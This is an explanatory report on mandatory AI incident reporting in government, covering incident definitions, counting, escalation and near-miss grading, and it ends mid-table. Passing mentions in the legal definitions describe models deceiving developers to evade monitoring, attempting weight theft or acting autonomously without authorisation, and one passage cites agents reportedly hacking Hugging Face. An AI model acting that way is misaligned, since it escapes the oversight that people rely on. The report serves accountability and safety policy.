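# Mandatory AI Incident Reporting in Government: Defining, Recording, Investigating and Correcting Failures

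## What AI incident reporting in government is

AI incident reporting in government means that public agencies record failures of the AI systems they use, find out why they happened, and make changes in response. An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as when a family loses a benefit it qualifies for or a doctor acts on a false AI-generated line in a patient's notes. A near-miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either by luck or because a person or safeguard stopped it. Reporting is mandatory if a rule requires people or agencies to report such events, and voluntary if the rule only allows them to. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have long had such reporting systems, but few agencies have one for AI.

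### Why testing beforehand is not enough

Agencies usually try to catch failures by testing a system before they deploy it. Amsterdam did this with unusual care when it built Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that officials consulted outside experts, ran bias tests and left out factors such as gender and nationality. An early version wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city reweighted the training data and tested again, and the gap nearly disappeared.

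Then, from June to August 2023, the city ran the model on every incoming application. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that obtained the results, found that the bias had returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that one would find a real problem barely changed.

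The model's cut-off for suspicion was probably too low, which would explain part of this. More than half of the past cases in the training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives a broader reason to expect surprises: accidents become inevitable over time in complex systems, and general-purpose models (those, like chatbots, that people can use for many tasks) may show abilities after release that nobody tested for.

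Amsterdam discovered the problem itself by comparing the model's flags with investigators' findings, and it shelved the project that November. Agencies that don't check their own systems tend to learn about problems from outsiders. Rotterdam suspended its own fraud model after a Lighthouse Reports investigation. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, and campaigners have since taken the matter to court.

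Failures discovered late can harm many people, as happened when Britain's tax office, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), used a data-matching tool that did not involve AI. HMRC compared child benefit claims with travel records to find families who had left the country. In a 2024 pilot it also checked payroll records, which removed 12% of the matches. Of the remaining enquiries, 61% involved an ineligible claim, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC later dropped the payroll check, which an MP quoted in the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* called a "costly error". Around 23,800 families lost payments in late 2025. About 13,700 of them were entitled to the money and about 9,600 were not, a "success rate" of 40%, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits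 to resume*. Journalists at The Detail and the Guardian uncovered the wrongful stops, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data*.

The missing check does not seem to explain the whole drop. Adding the 12% back into the pilot, and assuming that all of those families were entitled, lowers the pilot's 61% only to about 54%. Either the later claimants differed from those in the pilot or something else had gone wrong, and an investigation is needed to tell which.

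### How much AI agencies use

Such failures have more chances to occur as US federal agencies use more AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes a yearly inventory of these uses. The 2025 edition lists 3,611, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies class 445 of them as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people, and 215 of the 445 belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the total grew 69% from 2024, while Government Executive reports 105% because it starts from a lower 2024 count. About half of the Social Security Administration's uses (17) support benefits processing and service delivery.

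These numbers can overstate or understate how much AI the government uses. NASA told FedScoop that its count rose from 18 to 425 mainly because it began to list research projects (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* lists only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses as in deployment or pilot. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, so their systems for choosing targets or analysing intelligence do not appear. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies declare many off-the-shelf commercial products in bulk.

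The bigger problem for incident reporting is that the headline count of AI uses does not show how much each one is used. One entry may be a prototype that three people tried, while another may be a system that touches millions of claims. Calculating a failure rate requires a denominator, such as the number of decisions, which the count does not provide. Information on safeguards is also incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the information on risk measures that OMB requires.

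### Agency reports and company reports

The term "AI incident reporting" is used for two practices. In agency reporting, which this report covers, a public body reports failures in its own use of AI to its management and to a central office or overseer. In company reporting, AI firms tell the government about failures of their products, wherever they occur.

Much of the policy debate concerns companies. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a system for reporting harms after release, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wants a national database, with compulsory reports for events such as deaths and disruption to critical infrastructure. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer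 of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objected that sweeping requirements would burden firms, yield little useful information and expose firms to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that firms that take part can show a court they acted with care.

Thierer's worry about useless paperwork also applies to agencies, but their reports contain different information from developers' reports. A developer knows how its model works, while the agency that deploys it knows what the caseworker saw on the screen, what she did next and what happened to the claimant. Neither can reconstruct a failure alone, and they are often separate organisations. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed federal uses whose origin is listed in the inventory. An agency's investigators will often need the vendor's logs, and the vendor may never learn of the failure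 unless the agency reports it to them.

### A benefits agency as an example

In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency uses an AI tool to flag suspect claims, and caseworkers review every flag before the agency stops any payment.

| In one year | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims the tool screens | 100,000 |
| Claims it flags as suspect | 5,000 |
| Wrong flags among them | 1,000 |
| Wrong flags that caseworkers catch (90%) | 900 |
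| People who wrongly lose payment | 100 |

One in five of the tool's flags is wrong, but only one in a thousand of the agency's claimants wrongly loses money. The harm depends as much on the caseworkers who review the flags as on the tool. If they were rushed and caught 80% of the wrong flags instead of 90%, 200 people would wrongly lose payment instead of 100, even though the software hadn't changed. Without any review, 1,000 people would.

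These assumptions are generous. In the HMRC rollout, more than half of the stopped payments were stopped by mistake. Not every agency can count on having someone to review each flag either, according to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture cited in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026).

### From detection to shared lessons

Between a wrong flag and a better system lie several steps, and each works only with what the step before hands over.

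The first step is detection, which happens when a claimant appeals, a caseworker overturns a flag, or an analyst notices that flags in one district have doubled. Each of these raises a suspicion about a particular case, and that suspicion is easily lost. A caseworker who clears one of the 900 wrong flags has done her job and moves on to the next file. Unless somebody counts the cleared flags, her managers don't learn how often the tool is wrong.

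A report brings that suspicion to someone with a duty to act on it. The record then puts it into a standard form and preserves details that would otherwise be lost, such as which version of the tool was running, what data it had, what score it gave and what the caseworker could see. Comparable records let an analyst look across cases. If 60 of the 100 people who lost payment had recently moved house, the analyst could find that pattern, which no single caseworker would have noticed.

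Investigators then look for the causes of the pattern. The tool may treat a second address as a sign of fraud, the screen may show a score without reasons, or managers may allow only four minutes per file. Each cause needs a different repair, so the agency must identify the cause before it changes anything. Correction means that a named person makes the change by a set date and somebody checks that wrong flags among people who moved house have fallen. The agency should repay the 100 people without waiting for any of this. Finally, it tells the developer and other agencies with similar tools what it found, so that they can better detect the same problem.

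When an early step in incident reporting fails, the later steps have nothing to work on. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) described such a failure in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). The department gives its staff two general-purpose chatbots, which clinicians use to draft notes and summarise patients' care. Elham Asgari and colleagues, whom VA OIG cites, measured a 1.5% rate of fabricated content in AI-written clinical documentation and judged 44% of the fabrications serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

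The department also has an established patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. VA OIG searched it for mentions of AI and found none.

That does not mean there were no failures. A safety manager may file an event by what happened to the patient and never identify the chatbot's part in it, and the form's list of causes had no entry for AI. AI-drafted notes are not marked, so nobody can go back and look for a pattern. Without a count of failures or a measure of how much clinicians use the chatbots, the department cannot calculate a failure rate. VA OIG (2026) had already warned in January that there was no formal mechanism to "identify, track, or resolve risks" from generative AI. The department has since set a target date of April 2027 for adding an AI category to the form, considering AI in its root cause analyses, and training staff to recognise such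 events.

### Learning and accountability

People want a reporting system to support both learning, so that the same failure does not happen again, and accountability, so that whoever caused harm answers for it and puts it right. Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries, observe that a system could in theory serve both goals but that few do, because the goals often call for opposite design choices.

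Suppose, for example, that one caseworker at the benefits agency let through 15 of the 100 wrong flags. To learn from this, the agency needs her to admit that she had stopped reading the files closely because the tool was usually right. She is unlikely to say so if she might lose her job. A system built for learning offers confidentiality or protection from punishment, as aviation's does, and encourages reports of near-misses. But a claimant who went six weeks without money wants an admission, repayment and someone held responsible. Those demands favour compulsory reports, named parties, published facts and consequences, and the prospect of consequences gives the caseworker good reason to keep quiet.

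Wei and Heim propose running a separate system for each goal. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also favours a combination of mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public, with an independent board to investigate significant incidents. Its review of healthcare found that voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare, which is a reason not to rely on goodwill. Reporting can be mandatory without being punitive, because a rule can require an agency to report an incident and still protect the employee who spoke up.

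Accountability also works differently for public bodies. Fining an agency largely moves public money from one account to another, so the pressure has to come from legislators, auditors, courts and the press, who need facts. In the West Midlands, police used a claim about a football match that had never taken place to help justify banning an Israeli club's supporters from a game in Birmingham. The chief constable repeatedly told Parliament that AI had played no part. Weeks later, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, he acknowledged that Microsoft's Copilot had invented the claim. The event is now publicly listed as *Incident 1400* in the AI Incident Database, which outsiders maintain. If the force had recorded which passages in its intelligence file came from an AI tool, the chief constable could have checked that record before he answered. Such a record is as useful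 for preventing further errors as it is for answering MPs' questions.

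## What counts as an AI incident

A rule that makes agencies report AI incidents has to specify which events staff should report. At the benefits agency, the 100 cases in which people wrongly lost payment clearly belong in the record. It is less clear whether to include the 900 wrong flags that caseworkers caught, or a tool that gets slightly worse each month without any obvious failure. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their working definition covers both harms and near-misses, but they don't present it as ready for practical use.

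Five definitions show the range of ways to define an AI incident. The OECD wrote one so that countries could compare their experience, and the AI Incident Database uses another to catalogue failures that have become public. The EU and California wrote theirs to require companies to report incidents to governments. Only the fifth, in a House defence bill from May 2026, concerns a government department's own AI.

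### What each definition covers

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, publishes definitions that many others use. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". In safety work, a hazard usually means a dangerous condition before anything has happened, but the OECD's term also includes near-misses.

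*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. The definition includes "alleged" because the editors work from public sources and do not rule on every claim. They file a danger that has not yet produced an event as an "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls the definition "eventy" because something has to have happened.

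The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act never defines the word "incident" on its own. Companies can find more detail in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

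The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which applies to developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), sets a much higher bar for a "critical safety incident". The term covers cases where a "catastrophic risk" comes true, meaning a risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. It also covers death or injury that results from a loss of control over the model, or from someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned). Finally, it covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026),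 New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition.

The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a reporting programme inside the Department of Defense. A "covered AI incident" is an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission guardrails
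- materially degrades mission performance or reliability, in real use or in a realistic test setting
- operates in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm

Only the first of these requires actual harm. A surveillance drone that leaves its approved area and lands safely would count, and so would a translation tool whose accuracy drops enough to delay analysts. The bill separately defines a "covered AI vulnerability" as an exploitable weakness or systemic issue that could affect a mission, create a safety risk or lead to unintended behaviour. The department would have to require prompt reports of both incidents and vulnerabilities.

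### The Senate's list of events

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, also concerns the Pentagon but defines a "covered incident" by listing events. Most are security problems: theft of model weights (including attempts by the model itself), approaches by foreign adversaries, a compromised supply chain, tampering with training data or safety filters, and the discovery of a material vulnerability. The list also includes "materially concerning model behavior", such as deception or unauthorised autonomous action, if nobody had previously disclosed it to the department. The Secretary of Defense can add anything else that needs timely notice.

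The two bills would cover different events. Suppose an AI tool suggests a building as a target because its map is out of date, an officer approves the strike, and civilians die. The House definition probably covers this event because the deaths are unintended harm. Nothing on the Senate list plainly covers it, unless officials stretch the phrase about behaviour that poses a significant risk or the Secretary steps in. Now suppose an intruder copies a contractor's model weights and changes nothing. The theft is a covered incident under the Senate bill. Under the House bill, the weakness that let the intruder in would be a vulnerability, but the theft itself might not be an incident.

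A department's definition of an AI incident needs wording that covers bad strikes and wording that covers stolen models if it wants reports of both. Military units are well placed to notice the strikes, and contractors the thefts.

### Five points of difference

The OECD and EU definitions count only harm that has happened. California's does too, except for the part about deception. The AI Incident Database accepts near harm, but Atherton and McGregor require that something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually isn't, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The House bill has no such condition. It requires the avoided harm to have been "significant" but sets no minimum for harm that occurred.

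The definitions also differ in which harms they cover. Perset and Aranda include psychological harm, damage to reputation and financial loss, which they treat as harm to property. The EU definition covers breaches of fundamental rights. Its text does not require a breach to be serious, but the European Commission interprets it as if it did, and would make a breach reportable only if it significantly interferes with rights "on a large scale". The House bill mentions neither money nor rights, and covers them only as far as its "legal" guardrails protect them. That may suit a weapons programme, but a civilian agency that copied the wording would need to add both.

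In most agencies, a person acts on the AI's output before any harm occurs, so how a definition treats causation matters a great deal. The European Commission asks whether the harm would probably have happened without the incident or malfunction, and it accepts indirect causes. If a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on it, the patient's injury counts. Atherton and McGregor use nearly the same test. In California, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, harm from a frontier model combined with other software counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model materially contributed to it. The House bill uses only the word "causes". A programme manager could argue that the officer who approved a strike caused the deaths, not the software that recommended it. Adding the OECD's "directly or indirectly" would remove that excuse.

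The OECD and the AI Incident Database both count misuse by staff, and the OECD counts it whether or not it is intentional. California's definition would cover an insider who steals a model and causes injury, but it would cover an employee's everyday misuse only if the result is catastrophic. The European Commission includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. The two will be hard to tell apart. A caseworker who stops reading files closely because the tool is usually right is making a familiar error, but a supplier has every reason to call it unexpected. The EU's rules on medical devices handle this better, because their definition of an incident includes user errors that come from a device's ergonomic features, so a confusing screen counts as part of the failure. The House bill describes only what the system does and doesn't mention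 users.

A weakness that has not yet led to any event counts as a vulnerability under the House bill, a covered incident under the Senate bill if it is material, an issue in the AI Incident Database, and a hazard under the OECD definition if it could plausibly cause harm. The EU and California definitions do not cover it.

### The benefits example under each definition

The table applies the five definitions to four events at the benefits agency. It treats each definition as if it covered the agency's tool, although the House bill applies only to the Pentagon and California's law only to frontier developers.

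| Event | OECD | AI Incident Database | EU AI Act | California | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong flag stops a family's payment for six weeks | Incident | Incident | Unlikely for one family, possible for many | No | Probably |
| A caseworker clears a wrong flag before payment stops | Hazard | Probably not | No | No | Only if the harm avoided was significant |
| Staff use the fraud score to rank requests for emergency loans, with no known harm | Hazard | Issue | No | No | Probably, as use outside guardrails |
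| Wrong flags rise over a year from 1,000 to 1,500 | Incident once more people lose payment | Only if sources document specific losses | Malfunction, but reportable only if serious harm follows | No | Yes, if the decline is material |

Several of these answers are debatable. The House bill covers the wrongful stop only if lost income is a form of "operational" harm or the stop broke a legal guardrail. Under the EU definition, one family's inability to pay its rent might count as an incident on its own, because the European Commission lists the effect on people's livelihood among the signs of serious harm to property.

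The cleared flag is the hardest case to classify. Atherton and McGregor count it as near harm when a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. A caseworker who clears a flag also prevents a loss, but her review is part of the process the agency built around the tool, so it looks more like a safeguard working as designed. A public database may reasonably leave such cases out, but an agency needs those 900 cleared flags to know how often its tool is wrong.

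No one can date the fall in accuracy to a particular moment. If caseworkers still catch 90% of the wrong flags, 150 people a year lose payment instead of 100, and no single file shows that anything has changed. The House bill counts degraded performance as an incident. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude it unless there is evidence of meaningful effects. The European Commission calls a significant drop in accuracy a malfunction, but someone must still link it to serious harm.

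### One fault, many cases

Suppose 60 of the 100 wrongful stops happened because the tool treats moving house as suspicious, and the other 40 have nothing in common. The agency could report 100 incidents, one per person; 41 incidents, counting the address fault as one; or a single incident, the tool's poor performance that year. Each total is defensible, but a minister could not usefully compare totals from agencies that counted differently. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents among the field's unsolved problems, along with how to decide when an incident begins and ends.

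Counting incidents is harder for software than for most machinery, because a faulty rule applies to every file that meets its conditions. The AI Incident Database faced this problem early. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* introduced the "variant" because some machine-learning systems produce large numbers of incidents. A variant is a separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms as a known incident. A later news story or lawsuit about the same event goes into the existing record. Atherton and McGregor also let editors keep one record for a campaign and others for particular events within it, if each record is useful on its own. They warn against creating a record for every post or image just to increase the number of entries.

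An agency could adapt this by opening one record for the address fault, stating how many people it affected, and linking each person's case to it. The agency needs the individual cases anyway to repay people. But it usually learns the cause only after investigating, so it will have to begin with separate cases and merge them later, and early totals will change.

The choice of unit can also decide whether an event is reportable. If AI had caused HMRC's thousands of wrongful child benefit stops, an official looking at each one separately could have truthfully said that none breached rights "on a large scale". Any rule with a size threshold therefore needs a rule for adding cases together. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, find no such provision in California's law and no working method for doing this in the EU's. They point to the EU's Digital Operational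 Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

### Broad or narrow

The case for a narrow definition is that it reduces the work of reading and writing reports. The European Commission argues that limiting reports to serious incidents filters out information that authorities don't need to act on or know about. The time needed to write reports is easy to underestimate. If a full report takes two hours, reporting all 1,000 wrong flags at the benefits agency would take 2,000 hours a year, about one full-time job, compared with 200 hours for the 100 wrongful stops. Staff who fill in forms about trivial events may also come to treat serious ones as routine.

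A narrow definition can still be unclear. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticized the EU definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined. California's numerical thresholds are much easier to apply, but they leave a large gap. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users and still falls below both the 50-casualty and the $1 billion thresholds. Fischer and Presta write that no AI "breakout" so far, including the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the platform Hugging Face, has clearly met California's definition. Legislators may have wanted reports only of catastrophes, but a threshold that events almost never reach gives agencies almost no reports to learn from.

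Supporters of broad definitions worry most about small harms that add up to a large one. Perset and Aranda included the phrase "series of events" partly because smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. Gomez and colleagues cite the image generator in xAI's chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people an hour. They estimate that a single image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while the whole episode would score 4 or 5. Errors in benefit payments can also add up. A family that loses £50 may never complain, but if the same fault takes £50 from 20,000 families, the total loss is £1 million.

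An agency can address most of both sides' valid concerns by recording events widely but sending only serious events or clusters to a central office. Software can count cleared flags automatically, taking almost no staff time, and caseworkers can write a short report when someone is harmed or a tool leaves its approved use. CSET's mix of mandatory, voluntary and public reports has a similar logic, since a narrow reporting duty does less damage if people can still report what falls outside it. The arrangement fails if the agency records small events but nobody looks at them together.

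### When to escalate an event

A broad definition therefore also needs rules for deciding which events to escalate to more senior staff. The House bill would sort every report by whether it needs a local, programme-level or department-wide response, but it gives no criteria for choosing among them.

Gomez and colleagues offer a more detailed scheme for deciding when an incident needs international coordination. An assessor first checks whether AI helped cause the event and whether existing rules exclude the whole field. A few events, such as stolen model weights or help with a chemical or biological weapon, are escalated immediately even if no harm has followed. The assessor then looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and, if there are any, judges the whole group together. The remaining criteria are the type and severity of the harm, whether it crosses borders, whether it is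 irreversible, and whether a near-miss revealed a fault that other systems might share.

The researchers tried this on ten documented incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert, and three for neither. The Grok images qualified because they were grouped. But that case scored only 3 on the written severity scale in each separate category of harm, and the scheme requires a 4, so the result seems to have depended partly on the assessors' judgement. One of the three discarded incidents was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets. It was discarded because the scheme defers to existing rules that exclude military uses, an exclusion that a defence department could not copy.

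Ten incidents, none of them a benefits error, are a weak basis for an agency's rules, but parts of the scheme transfer easily. Instead of checking whether an incident crosses borders, a benefits agency could check whether other offices use the same tool. It could also measure size in several ways, as DORA does with thresholds that include more than 10% of users affected, more than 24 hours of disruption and more than €100,000 in financial impact. A wrongly stopped benefit would then be classed as local at first, as programme-level once several cases shared a cause, and as department-wide if other offices were at risk.

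None of this catches a slow fall in accuracy, because there is never an event for anyone to assess. Gomez and colleagues propose an approach from banking, where firms track fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The benefits tool normally produces about 83 wrong flags a month. If the agency set its tolerance at 100, a rise to 125 would trigger a review even if no single case looked unusual. They caution that reliable baselines need sustained data, and few bodies have recorded enough AI incidents to supply it. The agency could build one fairly quickly for a tool that flags 5,000 claims a year. It would still have to decide whether the baseline itself is acceptable, because a tool that has wrongly caused 100 people to lose their payments every year since its launch would never exceed its tolerance.

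## How near-misses are graded and what they reveal

Most of the wrong flags at the benefits agency do no harm, because caseworkers clear 900 of the 1,000 before any payment stops. Safety specialists in other fields study such near-misses closely, partly because they are far more common than accidents. From 1997 to 2000, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted 1,369 runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. Only three ended in an accident. Three accidents are too few to show which errors or airports are most dangerous, but 1,369 incursions might be enough.

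Investigators can also see from a near-miss which safeguards failed, which one worked, and what would have been left if it hadn't, whereas in an accident every safeguard failed. A wrong flag that a caseworker clears on first reading is less alarming than one that a clerk happens to notice an hour before the payment would have stopped, and grading is a way to record that difference.

### The nuclear precursor method

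The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades near-misses more precisely than almost any other organization. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a relief valve stuck open and part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier without damaging the core. A precursor is an event like the one at Davis-Besse, which could have led to a serious accident.

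For each event, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given what had already gone wrong. Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply, and its core stays safe as long as either of two backup generators starts. If each generator fails one time in 50, independently of the other, the conditional probability of core damage is 1/50 × 1/50, or 1 in 2,500. If one generator was already out for repair, the probability is 1 in 50. Even if a generator starts and nobody is hurt in both cases, core damage was 50 times more likely in the second.

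Real plants have many more safeguards, so the work takes three stages, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024):

1. A contractor checks each event report from the plants against a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of an emergency cooling system. About 85% of reports go no further.
2. An analyst looks for a simple reason to drop the event. The equipment may have been degraded but still able to do its job, or a rough calculation with pessimistic assumptions may show that the risk was tiny.
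3. For the remaining events, the analyst takes a computer model of that particular plant and changes it to match what happened. The first estimate gives the crew no credit for recovering from the failures, and the analyst then considers what the crew could have done. Other staff review the result, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any precursor.

The calculation depends on the type of event. If an event such as an emergency shutdown disrupted the plant, the analyst calculates the probability of core damage given that disruption. If a safeguard was out of order but wasn't needed during that time, the analyst calculates how much the probability of core damage rose while it was unavailable. When both apply, the analyst uses the higher number.

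| Probability of core damage, or increase in it | NRC's label |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | Significant precursor, which NRC reports to Congress |

(For upsets, the lowest threshold is higher at some plants, which keeps routine shutdowns off the list.)

A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama has one of the highest scores. An engineer started it while using a candle to check for air leaks, and it disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems. The NRC puts the probability of core damage at 0.4.

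An event can be a precursor even if nobody broke a rule. A separate NRC programme grades operators' failings, while the precursor analysis includes everything that was out of order at the time, even equipment down for planned maintenance. Agencies could usefully copy this approach, because a software update and a week of short staffing may both be within the rules but dangerous together.

The results also show why a simple count of near-misses can mislead. In 2024, screening removed 141 of 165 event reports, and nine of the remaining 24 events were precursors (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding that had no event report. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the total risk, so each carried, on average, nearly 70 times as much risk as one of the other 72.

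The method is limited by the quality of the plant models. A fire nearly caused an accident at Browns Ferry, yet most models still leave out internal fires, internal floods or both, so analysts have to judge those risks from other evidence.

### Aviation's severity classes

Aviation mostly uses simpler grades. FAA's *Runway Incursions* lists four categories for incursions that do not end in a collision:

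- A: the parties narrowly avoided a collision
- B: they came closer together, with a significant potential for collision, and may have needed urgent evasive action
- C: there was ample time or distance to avoid a collision
- D: there was no immediate safety consequence, as when a vehicle is alone on the runway

Graders consider how much time people had to react, what evasive action they took, the conditions, and the speed and closeness of the aircraft or vehicles. They don't need a computer model, but their grades depend heavily on luck. *Re-Evaluating* (Werfelman, 2016) describes research by Sybert Stroeve and colleagues on several cases in which pilots lined up on a runway without permission. The error was the same each time, but the grade was A, C or D depending on whether another aircraft was about to land. Only 1.2% of incursions in the FAA data received an A or B. Stroeve's team warned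 that safety managers may overreact to these incursions and neglect the same errors in the other 98.8%.

One proposal would grade each runway incursion by what could have followed from the way it began. It sets out 169 scenarios, such as a lost pilot in a small plane entering a runway as a large plane takes off. Of 232 past incursions, 98.7% fitted at least one scenario, but 31% fitted several, often because the record omitted what the pilot or driver had intended. An agency grading incidents this way would need to record what its caseworker thought she was doing, as well as which button she pressed.

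Since 2020 the EU has had a scheme that grades events by their potential harm and the strength of the remaining safeguards. In EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme*, the grader first identifies the most likely type of accident and how many people it could have killed, which together give a letter. X, the worst, means more than 100 possible deaths. The grader then identifies the safeguard that stopped the event and adds up the weights of that safeguard and any that remained behind it. Safeguards that had already failed or came earlier in the sequence don't count.

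Suppose an airliner with 150 people aboard nearly hits another aircraft on the runway. If a warning system prevents the collision (weight 3), with a last-second manoeuvre (1) and luck (1) still available had it failed, the weights total 5. The conversion table turns that into grade X3, an "elevated" risk. If the warning fails and a last-second manoeuvre prevents the crash, with only luck remaining, the total is 2 and the grade is X1, a "high" risk. When events are added together, an X1 counts for 100,000 points and an X3 for 1,000. An accident that causes minor injuries also counts for 1,000, so a near-miss can count for 100 times as much as an accident that hurts someone.

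However, the scheme gives the same grade to a collision avoided by last-second skill and one avoided by luck, although an organisation can train people only in skill. If the manoeuvre had also failed and the aircraft had missed each other by chance, the total would be 1 and the grade would still be X1.

Information about how safeguards performed can be useful even without a score. The UK Airprox Board's *Analysis of Airprox in UK Airspace* covers 298 close approaches between aircraft in 2024, of which 120 carried a risk of collision. It also lists which safeguards performed worst. The board could fully evaluate 16 encounters with drones, and in 15 of them the pilot of the crewed aircraft never knew the drone was there. The board learned from these near-misses that a rule relying on pilots to see and avoid drones offers little protection.

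### Heinrich's ratio and the catch rate

Many safety managers have assumed that near-misses and accidents rise and fall together. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. If that ratio were fixed, an organisation could prevent major injuries just by reducing minor events, and could track its progress by counting them.

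Runway data do not fit a fixed ratio. The business aviation association NBAA (2025) reports that from 2023 to 2024 the overall rate of runway incursions in the United States fell by 12.1%, while the rate of serious ones fell by 69%, from 0.400 to 0.124 per million operations. Ryan reports in *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* that the total fell by about 1% the next year, while the number of severe incursions rose by 44%. That rise was probably from 9 events to 13, which could easily be chance. The earlier fall is harder to attribute to chance because, at current traffic levels, it means a drop from more than 20 severe events to fewer than 10.

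Heinrich was partly right, because minor and major events can share causes. Stroeve's team found the same errors behind mild and severe incursions. But the proportion of minor events that turn into accidents depends on circumstances and safeguards, which change.

The benefits example makes this easy to see. Let the catch rate be the share of wrong flags that caseworkers clear before anyone loses money. Then:

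expected harms = wrong outputs × (1 − catch rate)

near-misses = wrong outputs × catch rate

With 1,000 wrong flags and a catch rate of 90%, there are 900 near-misses and 100 harms, a ratio of 9 to 1. If the catch rate drops to 70%, there are 700 near-misses and 300 harms, a ratio of about 2 to 1. Harm has tripled, but a manager who sees only the 22% fall in near-misses might think the team is doing better.

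The same fall could also have a good cause or a trivial one:

| What happened | Wrong flags | Catch rate | Near-misses recorded | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |
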